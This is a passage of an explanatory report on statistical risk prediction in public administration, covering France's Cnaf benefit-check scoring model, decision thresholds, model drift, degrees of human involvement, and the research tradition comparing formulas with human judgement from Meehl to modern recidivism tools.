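# Fully automated statistical prediction in public administration and the role of human judgement

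## What an automated prediction pipeline is and how it runs

Statistical prediction in public administration means using a fixed formula, fitted to past records, to estimate something an agency does not yet know about a case, such as whether a benefit claim contains an error or whether a child is likely to come to harm. Agencies have more cases than their staff can examine, and officials do not always treat similar cases alike. Högberg (2023), in *Big data*, an encyclopedia entry on automated decision-making in public policy, lists efficiency, consistency and fairness as the usual motives, with staff shortages and tight budgets as underlying causes. The prediction need not lead to a sanction. For example, a government directorate in France uses an algorithm called Signaux faibles to look for firms that need support to avoid bankruptcy, according to a hearing record of the Assemblée nationale,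 the lower house of the French parliament.

A prediction pipeline is a scheduled, automated process that takes data from records, computes a prediction for each case and passes it on. In some agencies, an official reads the prediction and decides. In others, the prediction takes effect without an official considering the case, which makes the decision fully automated. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, insist on separating the prediction, the decision and the eventual outcome, because a model can predict well on past data even when the decisions people make with it improve nothing.

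### Fitted formulas and written rules

Statistical prediction differs from rule-based software, though public debate often confuses the two. Rule-based software applies rules that someone has written down, such as paying an allowance if income is below a limit, and estimates nothing from past outcomes. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call such systems "hand-coded" and give the examples of software that decides eligibility for benefits in Florida, Texas and California. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, falls outside this category because its weights come from a regression on historical child welfare records.

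If a rule-based system withholds money that the law grants, someone wrote the rule badly or gave the system bad data, and a programmer can in principle find the fault. A statistical model, by contrast, can work exactly as its builders intended and still be wrong about many individuals, since four in five cases with a 20% risk are fine.

Some statistical models are easier to understand than some sets of written rules. An expert can read the coefficients of a simple regression, while thousands of interlocking rules can be too complex for anyone to follow. Written rules can also be biased. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine one that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment and so denies them to women on maternity leave. Researchers also sometimes fail to distinguish between types of system. Of 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025, Rystrøm and colleagues judged that 31% opened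 with the dangers or promises of one type of system and then studied another, and that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they had studied could support.

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), runs both kinds. Its local offices pay 13.8 million households a month, largely based on what claimants declare. According to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a technical note on its statistical model, the offices carried out 31.5 million checks in 2024. Of these, 92% were automatic corrections made after exchanging data with other bodies, such as the employment service. The statistical model accounted for 166,000 checks, under 1% of the total, but for nearly half of those that inspectors made on site. So the checks that run without an official seem to be mostly record matching, while the cases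 the statistical model selects go to a person.

The statistical part is the contested one. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) describes a challenge to the score that has been before France's highest administrative court since October 2024. The campaigners object to the extent of the surveillance and to what they regard as discrimination against the poorest. Cnaf published the source code when it put a new model into service in January 2026, according to its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). The published code makes this pipeline easier to follow from end to end than most, though the technical account comes from the agency itself.

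### Building the model

Someone first has to choose the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. Cnaf's is an overpayment of at least €600 in total that has run for at least six months. Each part of that definition is a policy choice. The six months are there to leave out errors that would have sorted themselves out. The restriction to overpayments is more contentious, because claimants also receive too little, and a quarter of the money that checks put right is money owed to them. Cnaf's defence is that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, against 10% of underpayments. The figure of €600 dates from the previous model, and since benefits have risen with inflation it now takes in smaller errors than it did. When members of the agency's ethics committee wondered what a target of €1,000 would do, the answer was that nobody could tell without building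 a whole new model. (Audits of other systems have turned up targets that stood in badly for what the agency cared about, a matter for a later section.)

The next step is to collect past records. The results of earlier checks are a poor source, because inspectors chose those files for looking suspicious and nobody knows what the unchecked files contained. Cnaf avoids this problem, known as selective labels, by drawing 6,000 files a year at random and checking all of them. The data for the new model came from two years of this survey, 12,000 files covering October 2021 to March 2023. Inspectors found an overpayment that met the definition in 18% of these files.

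Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce those known results. Cnaf uses logistic regression, an old and fairly readable method. If p is the probability that a file is in the target, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is a fact about the file and each b a weight that the fitting procedure estimates. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds. A fact with weight b multiplies the odds by e to the power b, the odds ratio, and Cnaf prints these ratios in full. Receiving more than €250 a month of the prime d'activité, a top-up for low earners, has a ratio of 2.7. Having a professional guardian manage the file has a ratio of 0.3, which Cnaf explains by the help such claimants get with their forms.

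A file whose risk would otherwise be 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, has odds of 0.25. The top-up multiplies these odds by 2.7, to 0.675, which is a risk of about 40%. A guardian would then lower the odds to about 0.2, a risk of 17%. Odds ratios are easy to misread, since a ratio of 2.7 might suggest that the risk nearly triples, when here it doubles.

The builders also decide which facts the formula may use. Cnaf left out gender and address because the benefit rules don't depend on them. It also left out nationality, although the rules differ for foreigners, as well as earlier checks, disputes and the claimant's contacts with the agency. Seventeen variables remained in the main version.

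The model then needs to be tested on cases that were not used to fit it. Any fitting procedure picks up some chance patterns in its sample as well as real ones, so a model looks better on the files it was fitted to than it will on new ones. The usual remedy is to hold back some of the records, score them and compare the scores with the known results. Cnaf ran tests between April and July 2025. Its *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the minutes of an October meeting, records that the new model did better than the old one in both the share of tested files that met the definition and the average overpayment, but gives no figures. The technical note describes no held-back sample and includes no standard measures of accuracy, so although a reader can work out how a file gets its score, they can't tell how often a high score is right.

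### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example of such measures, 2,000 of 100,000 claims are wrong. A model flags 5,000 claims, including 1,000 of the wrong ones.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The 4,000 correct claims that the model flags are false positives, and the 1,000 wrong claims that it misses are false negatives. One flag in five is right, and the model finds half of the errors. It classifies 95% of all claims correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when errors are rare.

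Whether one correct flag in five is good depends on the alternative. At two hours a review, officials spend 10,000 hours on the 5,000 flagged claims and find 1,000 errors, or ten hours per error. Reviewing every claim would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred per error, but would also find the 1,000 errors that the flags miss. Reviewing 5,000 claims drawn at random would find only about 100 errors. Real systems can do much worse. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test in which a widely used hospital warning model for sepsis missed 67% of the patients who had the condition while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

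Two further measures assess the risk scores before a threshold is set for flagging claims. AUC is the chance that a random positive case (here a wrong claim) scores above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the model in the example gave one score to all flagged claims and a lower score to the rest, with ties counting as half, its AUC would be about 0.73. AUC can reach that level even when four in five flags are mistaken, because it does not account for how rare wrong claims are.

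A model is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of claims scored at 20% turn out to be wrong. Halving every score would spoil calibration but leave AUC unchanged, because the order stays the same. An agency that works down a ranked list mostly needs the order to be right near the top. Calibration matters much more when a fixed score triggers an action, or when an official reads a score of 20% as a 20% chance that the claim is wrong.

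### Setting the threshold

A threshold determines how cases are treated based on their scores, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the next 5,000 claims on the list contain 400 wrong ones. Flagging them too raises the number of wrong claims found from 1,000 to 1,400, but each extra one takes 25 hours to find, and the agency bothers another 4,600 people whose claims are correct.

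In principle, the threshold should depend on how much good and harm the action does. Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong, B the good done by acting on a wrong claim, and L the harm done by acting on a correct one. Acting is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × L, or equivalently when p is greater than L / (B + L). If wrongly stopping someone's benefit does four times as much harm as rightly stopping one does good, the threshold should be 80%. A letter asking for payslips does far less harm, so its threshold can be low, ignoring staff time. The flags in the example are right 20% of the time, which may well justify the letter but is far below the 80% needed to stop a benefit. No statistical method supplies B and L. Unless someone judges them, the agency sets the threshold without weighing the good against the harm.

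In practice the number of staff often determines how many cases are checked. Cnaf gives its inspectors a list in descending order of score, and they get as far down it as their time allows. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group, puts the top 1% of scores at 138,000 files and the top 5% at 690,000. How far the inspectors get also affects whom they check, so a staffing decision changes the mix of people checked even if the model stays the same. The working group expected single-parent families to make up about half of the checks if inspectors covered the top 1%, and 40 to 43% if they covered the top 5%.

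### Scoring, routing and logging

Once the pipeline is in service, Cnaf computes a score for every claimant every month. The calculation currently combines two models, one for the months before a March 2025 reform and one for the months since. The reform, which took effect across France, pre-fills claimants' income declarations for the two benefits most exposed to mistakes, which changed the pattern of errors. Checks cover the previous two years, so Cnaf weights the two models by the number of those months that fall on each side of the reform. For a file scored at the start of January 2026, 14 of the previous 24 months came before the reform and 10 after. If the first model gives 0.6 and the second 0.3, the combined score is (14 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3) / 24, or 0.475. The first model's share shrinks every month and reaches zero in March 2027.

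Routing sends each case to the person or system that acts on it. At Cnaf, the score is one of several considerations. Inspectors plan site visits to limit travel, may use other information, and must leave a minimum interval between two model-based checks of the same household. The agency lengthened this interval from 12 or 18 months to 24 months, starting in March 2026. About a third of model-based checks take place on site and the rest on paper.

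A pipeline also needs a log that records, for each case, the data as they stood on the day of scoring, the version of the model, the score, what the official did and the result of any check. The first three are needed to reconstruct later why a claimant came under scrutiny, and the last two to tell whether officials follow the score and whether they are right to. Cnaf's technical note does not describe a log, but the agency plans to track the share of files still unchecked after several months, broken down by score, which would be hard to do without one.

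### Drift and retraining

A model reflects the period its data came from, so it becomes less accurate as people, rules or records change. This loss of accuracy, called drift, is not visible in the scores, because the pipeline keeps producing numbers in the same form every month.

The builders of Cnaf's previous model fitted it in 2018 to data from October 2015 to March 2017, and the offices used it from late 2019 until the end of 2025. The model did not account for the government's reforms of the prime d'activité in 2019 and housing benefit in 2021, or for the pre-filled declarations that followed. By its last months in service, its data were roughly nine to ten years old.

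Frequent retraining may counter drift, but it can also entrench a model's early mistakes. If the new training data come only from checks the model prompted, they cover only the kinds of file it already selects. Cnaf leaves each model unchanged for several years to avoid this feedback loop, and accepts the risk of drift. The yearly random sample could allow retraining without the loop, because it supplies new results from households the model did not select. This requires checking 6,000 households a year without suspecting them of anything.

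The agency's monitoring plan uses the same idea. Cnaf will track the share of checked files that contain an overpayment and the amounts involved, and will compute the same figures for a random draw and for a simple rule that picks the households with the largest benefits. These comparisons will help explain any fall in the model's hit rate, since the model may have deteriorated or errors may have become rarer. Pre-filling declarations should make errors rarer, and Cnaf reported a year into the reform that claimants were accepting 96% of the pre-filled declarations without changes. If errors have become rarer, the random draw will also contain fewer of them.

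Even the new model was out of date from the start, because its data end two years before the reform went nationwide. Its builders had to estimate what the errors would look like once most of claimants' income was pre-filled. They also added a warning sign that was possible only under the new system. If a claimant has corrected the pre-filled income downwards at least twice, by more than €150 a month on average, and no specialist has verified the correction, the odds rise by a factor of 2.9. The ethics working group called the model transitional.

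### Four degrees of human involvement

The same pipeline can leave an official with much to decide or with nothing. Högberg reports a common division into street-level work, which has no automation, screen-level work, which software supports, and system-level work, which software does entirely. Högberg also reports a finer scheme of six types by the researcher Roehl. For predictions, four degrees of automation cover most of what matters to the person concerned.

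In the first, an official sees a score and decides. Cnaf describes its own practice this way, and the working group supported this by noting that, under the old model, inspectors had not checked 37% of the files scoring 0.9 or more within twelve months. This figure is weaker evidence of judgement than it looks, because the minimum interval between checks, the travel plans and a shortage of inspectors would all leave high-scoring files unchecked without anyone having thought about them. According to the same minutes, inspectors check the top 1% almost exhaustively. The group warned that a court may treat a score as an automated decision if it influences the outcome decisively enough, regardless of who signs at the end.

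At the second degree, the system proposes an action that goes ahead unless an official overrides it. Suppose payments on a flagged claim will stop on Friday unless an official releases it. If the official does nothing, whether because they are busy or because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), the payments stop. At the first degree, the same inaction would have let them continue.

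In the third arrangement, the output takes effect at once and an official considers the case only if the person appeals. If flags stop payment, the 4,000 people wrongly flagged in the example lose money they are owed, whereas a review would only have inconvenienced them. Appeals also reduce the time the agency saves. It no longer spends 10,000 hours on reviews, but if all 4,000 people appeal, and an appeal takes the same two hours as a review, it spends 8,000 hours on appeals. The agency saves more time when fewer of them appeal. If only a quarter do, it spends 2,000 hours, and the other 3,000 people go on losing their money.

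In the fourth degree, no official is involved at any stage. People still shape the result by choosing the target variable, the records and the threshold. Högberg mentions the argument that the real decisions in such systems are made at the design stage and the rest is computation. But the designers made decisions about categories of files without considering the particular claimant in each case.

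An official who reviews flags, at any degree, can catch only false positives. The 1,000 wrong claims that the model missed are among the 95,000 it did not flag, and nobody looks at those unless a random draw or some other check picks them up. This is true even in an agency where a person decides on every flag.

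## Why formulas predict better on average, and what they cannot see

An agency that keeps an official in its pipeline pays for that person's time, so it matters whether the official would predict better than the formula from the same file. Psychologists were debating this before agencies had computers. The psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which examines when clinicians should trust their own judgement and when they should trust a table of past results. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reconstructs Meehl's case mathematically to explain why his conclusion has held up so well.

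### Meehl's question

In the 1940s, applying statistics to individuals was still controversial. The psychologist Gordon Allport thought it was plainly wrong to conclude that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents do. In his view, the delinquent either will or won't reoffend, for reasons to do with his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar objection in medicine by arguing that if every patient were unique in the relevant sense, a doctor's experience would be as useless as a statistician's table, because both are based on earlier patients. Meehl ended up closer to Hill, but he also wanted to say exactly which predictions statistics was good for.

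Meehl limited the question to problems with a small number of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Clinicians and formulas had to work from the same information, which could include interviews and a clinician's own observations, because he was comparing only ways of combining facts, which he treated as separate from collecting them. He scored both by their average success over many cases.

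Meehl concluded that under these conditions statistical prediction would never do worse than clinical judgement. Most comparisons support him, from Ernest Burgess's 1928 parole study to the meta-analyses of the 2000s, which the next section covers.

Some of public agencies' work fits these conditions well. A benefit file either contains an overpayment or doesn't, most of the relevant facts are in a database, and there are enough files to calculate an average. Working out what help a family needs fits much less well, because there is no short list of possible answers.

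### Recht's derivation

Recht's explanation starts by grouping cases whose records are identical. Let x be a case's record, and let y be 1 if the outcome occurs (say, the claim turns out to be wrong) and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule S(p, y) sets the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, so a lower score is better. Since both sides may use only the record, two cases with the same record must get the same prediction. If n_x of the N cases have the record x, and the outcome occurs in a fraction q_x of them, then

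average penalty = Σ (n_x / N) × [q_x S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) S(p_x, 0)]

where the sum runs over all the different records. Each bracket concerns a single group, so the way to make the total as small as possible is to make each bracket as small as possible. The only thing in the bracket that describes the group is q_x. Once someone has chosen S, the best prediction for a group therefore depends on the group's outcome rate and on nothing else.

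Suppose 40 claims have identical records and 16 of them are wrong, a rate of 0.4. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the gap between the prediction and the outcome. Predicting 0.4 for every claim gives an average penalty of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.24, which is the lowest possible when every claim gets the same prediction. Predicting 0.5 gives 0.25, and predicting 0 gives 0.4.

The best prediction from the same rate can change with the scoring rule. If all mistakes in yes-or-no predictions count equally, it is best to call all 40 claims correct and accept 16 mistakes. If missing a wrong claim counts three times as much as a false alarm, it is best to flag all 40, because the 24 false alarms add 24 penalty points and the 16 misses would have added 48. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the way the choice of metric determines the best procedure. With any of these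 metrics, the best procedure is to look up a rate and act on it, as a statistical formula does.

In practice the agency has to estimate future rates from past cases, which works only if the future resembles the past. It also rarely has 40 identical records. With seventeen variables, as in the Cnaf model, many combinations will appear once or never, so the model has to estimate their rates from similar files. There are many ways to do this badly. Recht mentions models with too few facts, too many facts or uninformative ones, and says there are no very good methods for dealing with missing data, which is common in records about people.

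### Whether the contest is rigged

Recht describes Meehl's contest as a rigged game that statistical rules win "almost by definition". If that fully explained their success, we would learn little about officials from decades of studies.

The derivation shows only that nobody restricted to the record can beat a table of the true rates. An official who has learned from experience that about two in five claims of a certain kind are wrong might still equal the table, and might beat a badly fitted formula. Researchers had to compare officials' predictions with those of formulas to learn that officials so often do worse.

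Restricting both sides to the same data doesn't seem to explain the results either. Grove and Meehl (1996) report that the formula did as well or better in about 20 comparisons available by 1954, although the clinician had further information in several of them. If clinicians lost only because they couldn't use their extra knowledge, they should have won some of those. The complaint that these comparisons are artificial is also old. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work that shares its title with his book, concludes that he argued convincingly that the problem was real.

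Using averages is harder to defend as a standard for every setting. Recht objects that people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits that a statistical evaluation leaves out. The first objection seems weak as an argument about accuracy, because someone who knows of nothing special about their own case should want whichever procedure makes fewer mistakes, even if they care only about themselves.

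It is stronger as an argument about scope. If the record lacks an important fact about a claimant, the claimant has good reason to want a person to hear it, and any claimant may object that the agency is counting the wrong thing. Neither point contradicts Meehl, who claimed only that formulas do at least as well as human judgement on problems that meet his conditions. Recht also considers those conditions a useful guide to when to use statistics.

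But an agency can also create the conditions in which formulas predict well. If it reduces a family's circumstances to a set of checkboxes and asks only whether a child will enter care within two years, it has replaced an open question with one that suits a formula. The formula's success on the new question doesn't show that the agency lost nothing by dropping the old one.

### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

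*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, uses a model in which the judge and the machine can have different information. The machine's prediction is f(X), where X is what the data contain, such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U stands for facts about the case that the data leave out, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. ε is noise, meaning things that sway the judge but help little or not at all in predicting the outcome, such as fatigue or the defendant's demeanour.

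The functions f and g also differ, so a judge may make poor use of the recorded facts. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a simple two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants, although judges say they consider many more factors.

Replacing the judge with f(X) removes both U and ε. Whether predictions get better or worse depends on which mattered more, and the Brier score lets us compare them. Suppose that some of the 40 claims above come with an employer's letter, which the formula doesn't use. Of the 20 claims with a letter, 5 are wrong, and of the 20 without one, 11 are. An official who reads the letters and predicts 0.25 for claims with a letter and 0.55 for those without gets an average penalty of 0.2175, compared with 0.24 for the formula.

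Now suppose the official's predictions are also 0.1 too high or too low at random, depending on the day. This adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the penalty, which leaves the official slightly ahead at 0.2275. If the predictions are off by 0.2, the penalty rises to 0.2575 and the formula wins, even though the official knows more about every claim. For a group with outcome rate q,

official's average penalty = q(1 − q) − V_U + V_ε

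where V_U is the variance in risk that the unrecorded facts reveal, and V_ε is the variance that noise adds. This assumes that the official gives the unrecorded facts their proper weight and that the noise has nothing to do with the outcome. The formula's penalty is just q(1 − q), so the official does better only if V_U is larger than V_ε.

Useful information and noise are hard to separate in a real decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse as an example of useful information and demeanour as an example of noise, but a judge infers remorse largely from demeanour. Some human error is consistent bias rather than noise, as when a judge is always harsher towards one group. Replacing the judge with a formula removes this bias only if the records used to fit the formula are free of it.

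An agency can try to keep U and remove ε by recording more information. If staff entered the employer's letter as a field in the database, it would become part of X, and the formula could use it consistently. Meehl allowed for clinicians to work this way, as observers whose notes go into the calculation. Recht adds that large language models can now process detailed health records, so the range of machine-readable facts is growing. Still, a formula needs enough past cases with a given fact to estimate what difference it makes, and some facts rarely come up.

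### Broken legs and the break-even rate

Meehl's best-known example involves a fact that the formula leaves out. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows about the leg will put the chance of his going near zero, while the statistical table still gives 90%. Meehl accepted that people can take such facts into account and that the statistical methods of his time could not.

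The example works because the fact is easy to verify and nearly conclusive. A comparable case in a benefits office might be a claim flagged for undeclared wages that turn out to belong to someone else with the same name. An official's impression that a claimant sounds evasive is a much weaker reason to depart from the formula, though it may feel just as compelling.

Meehl's answer was to record how often clinicians are right when they say that a case is different. If they still do worse than the table, they should go by the table. This is what he meant by his closing line that "always the actuary will have the final word".

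The success rate that officials need depends on the stakes, just as the threshold for acting on a score does. If a right override gains b and a wrong one loses l, overriding pays on average when h, the share of overrides that are right, is high enough that

h > l / (b + l)

A formula that makes yes-or-no predictions in 1,000 cases might be right in 800 of them. Suppose an official overrides it in 100 cases. If 60 of the overrides are right, the official corrects 60 errors and introduces 40, which raises the number of correct predictions to 820. If only 40 are right, the number falls to 780. When correcting an error matters as much as introducing one, overrides must be right more than half the time to improve the results.

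The official who is right in 40 of 100 overrides may still be perceptive. The formula is wrong in one case in five, so 100 cases picked at random would include about 20 of its errors, and this official has found twice as many. But the other 60 overrides replaced correct predictions with wrong ones, so the official made the results worse overall. The task gets harder as the formula improves. If it were right in 950 of 1,000 cases, an official making 100 overrides would have to find all 50 of its errors to break even.

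Unequal stakes can reverse these results. In the previous section's example, wrongly stopping a benefit does four times as much harm as rightly stopping one does good. An official who releases a payment that the formula would have stopped therefore gains 4 if right and loses 1 if wrong, so the break-even rate is 20%. If 40 of 100 such overrides are right, the net gain is 100, even though the overrides reduce accuracy. An official who stops a payment that the formula would have let through gains 1 if right and loses 4 if wrong, and so needs to be right more than 80% of the time. If 60 of 100 such overrides are right, the net loss is 100. An agency with these values could sensibly let officials override freely in the claimant's favour and require strong evidence for overriding against them.

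The gain must also outweigh the time officials spend reading files, including the many they leave alone. The agency can only calculate h if it learns what happened in the cases officials overrode. If an official releases a payment and nobody checks the claim afterwards, the agency can't tell whether the override was right. Even with complete results, 60 successes in 100 overrides are compatible with a true rate between about 50% and 70%, so an agency can't say much about an official who has made only a couple of dozen.

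The rate may also change. Recht warns that people who spend too much time deferring to mechanical rules lose expertise and become complacent. An official kept on to spot the rare broken-leg case may be out of practice when one appears.

### Who is at risk and who would benefit

Agencies usually predict an outcome because they hope to change it, and the people most at risk aren't always the ones who would benefit most from help. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes this conflict in homeless services. Policy often gives priority to the most vulnerable household, while the measures used to evaluate caseworkers often favour the household that would benefit most.

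Suppose one household has an 80% chance of being homeless in a year's time, which a place in supported housing would reduce to 70%. Another has a 50% chance, which the same place would reduce to 20%. A model that predicts homelessness accurately will rank the first household higher, but giving the place to the second would reduce the risk of homelessness by three times as much.

To rank households by benefit, an agency has to estimate what would happen to each household with and without the place. Ordinary records contain only one of these outcomes for each household. Meehl's examples have the same gap, since predicting whether a patient will recover after a treatment doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered without it. A caseworker also sees only what followed the placement the household got, and may credit it with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

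Knowing exactly how much each household would benefit wouldn't settle who should get the place. Many people think the worst-off household has the stronger claim even if help does less for it, and measuring predictive accuracy can't prove them wrong. Nor can it settle which kinds of error are worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a stricter judge may simply be more willing to jail people who would not have reoffended in order to avoid releasing people who would. When sentencing, judges also consider retribution and deterrence. A decision that looks like a bad prediction may therefore combine a good prediction with other aims, which researchers call the omitted payoff problem.

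An official may depart from a formula because of an unrecorded fact, because of noise, or because the official weighs the consequences differently. Tracking how often these departures prove correct can help distinguish the first two, but it can't resolve a disagreement about weights. A fixed threshold has the advantage of applying the same weights to everyone, whereas different officials may treat claimants differently. But if the law requires officials to consider hardship in the individual case, fixed weights leave out part of what the law requires.

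### Rationing overrides

Pokharel and colleagues assume that officials can make only a limited number of overrides, because housing places are scarce and managers notice departures from the rule. Most other accounts treat each override as a separate choice. In their model, two households compete for one place in each period, and the default gives it to the household that is worse off. A caseworker has K overrides over T periods and can use one to give the place to the other household. The gain from an override is the difference between how much the two households would benefit from the place, or zero if the default has already chosen the one that would benefit more. If need is unrelated to benefit, the default chooses the household that would benefit more half the time.

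The best strategy is to override only when the gain today exceeds the value of saving the override for later. With one override and two periods, that value is the expected gain in the second period. If the second period is equally likely to offer no gain or a gain averaging 10 units, saving the override is worth 5 units, so the caseworker should use it today only for a gain of more than 5.

Multiplying every gain by 100 would also multiply this threshold by 100, so the caseworker would override just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, how often the caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not their size. When households' gains are nearly all alike, the caseworker in the two-period model uses the override in the first period about 35% of the time. In an extreme case where most gains are small and a few are enormous,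 the figure is under 1%, because it is worth waiting for one of the enormous gains.

This makes a low override rate hard to interpret. Officials who rarely depart from the formula may be accepting its output without thinking, or they may be saving their overrides for exceptional cases. The model overstates officials' judgement by assuming that they see the gain from each override exactly and so never make a wrong one. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that officials with imperfect information could apply the same kind of rule to the expected gain. They would then also face the break-even problem.

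The evidence in *Budgeting Discretion* comes from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, where caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, the scarcer and more intensive option. The caseworkers had no formula to override, so the researchers fitted a small decision tree to 34 facts about each household, treated its prediction as the usual practice, and counted any placement that differed as an override.

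Caseworkers' overrides shifted toward transitional housing when places there opened up. When 4.4 more households (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. The odds of the opposite override, from shelter to transitional housing, were 10% higher, though this result was only marginally significant. Overrides were also more common on Mondays, with odds 24% higher than from Tuesday to Friday. The model predicts more overrides early in the week when gains are fairly uniform, but Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the pattern, for instance if households that have waited over a weekend arrive in worse shape.

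These results show when caseworkers used discretion but not whether they used it well, because the data don't include the gains from each override. Some of the apparent overrides may also be normal decisions that the tree failed to capture. The link with vacancies is a plausible sign that caseworkers considered something missing from the households' records. But the number of free places is easy to record, so an agency could add it to a formula instead of relying on an official to consider it.

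## Comparisons of formulas and officials on past cases

Officials and formulas are easy to compare on past cases because the outcomes are already known. A researcher can give both the same old files, hide what happened next and count which was right more often. Psychologists and criminologists have run such tests for almost a century. The comparison is harder when an official's decision determined whether anyone could observe the outcome.

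### From parole files to meta-analyses

The earliest comparison that Meehl found came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. According to Recht, Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. Each fact scored 1 if it counted in the prisoner's favour and 0 if it didn't, and Burgess added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

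In a 1928 report, Burgess compared this score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who had come before the board. The psychiatrists marked each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Burgess predicted success for anyone with at least ten points and failure for everyone else.

| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
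| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| The other psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score roughly equalled the better psychiatrist in each column, a weaker result than its reputation suggests. But neither psychiatrist did well in both columns, and they could set hard cases aside as uncertain, while the score produced a prediction for every man. Recht mentions no held-back sample, so Burgess may have tested the score on the same men whose records he used to build it, which would have favoured the score.

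Later researchers pooled many comparisons of this kind. Recht reports the results of a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, which covered 136 predictions. In 46% of them, the formula was more accurate than the clinicians by about five percentage points or more. In 48%, the two were within about five points of each other, and in just under 6% the clinicians were clearly better. The margin also tended to be larger when the formula was better than when the clinicians were, and it was sometimes very large. Ægisdóttir and colleagues examined 48 predictions in 2006 and found that the formula was more accurate in 52%, the two were about even in 38%, and the clinicians were more accurate in 10%.

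Grove and colleagues included any mechanical procedure, even fixed rules not fitted to past outcomes. Ægisdóttir and colleagues concentrated on statistical formulas and got much the same result, so the mixture of methods doesn't seem to explain what Grove and colleagues found.

Many of the comparisons were near-ties. A tie favours the formula when an agency has to choose between a formula and an official, because the formula costs far less per case. But if an official has to read the file anyway, perhaps to work out what a family needs, a tie gives little reason to add a formula. Most of the comparisons came from medicine and psychology, so they are decent evidence about how people combine facts but weaker evidence about the judgement of a tax inspector with twenty years of experience of one industry.

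Some more recent comparisons have been less favourable to formulas. The computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) repeated the experiment and found nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other sets of cases. The gap was especially wide when participants did not learn after each answer whether they were right. Officials seldom get such feedback, so the results without it are probably closer to their situation.

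Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the evidence from criminal courts mixed. Experiments give people and formulas comparable tasks, but they leave out much of the information a judge would have. In studies of real decisions, judges have that information, but researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the judge had decided differently.

### How accurate the winning formulas are

A formula can outperform an official and still predict poorly if the official is barely better than chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six tools that American courts use before trial, including COMPAS. The review found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73, where random scoring would give 0.5.

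Tools for sentencing do about as well. A review of nine of them found AUC values from 0.42 to 0.82, or from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. An older meta-analysis of 68 studies in thirteen countries found an average of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. Very few validation studies report calibration, so it is often unclear whether reading a score as a 20% risk is correct.

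Most of the tools add up points or use an old regression method, but this simplicity may not explain their shortcomings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find only mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better. Complicated methods gain most when the data contain complicated patterns, as images and recordings do. A criminal record reduced to a few counts and dates contains far fewer such patterns.

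The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether far richer records would improve predictions. Its organisers, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, report the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They had data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth onwards, with nearly 13,000 variables per family. They asked 160 research teams to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had suffered material hardship or been evicted. They held back the true answers for some families to test the predictions.

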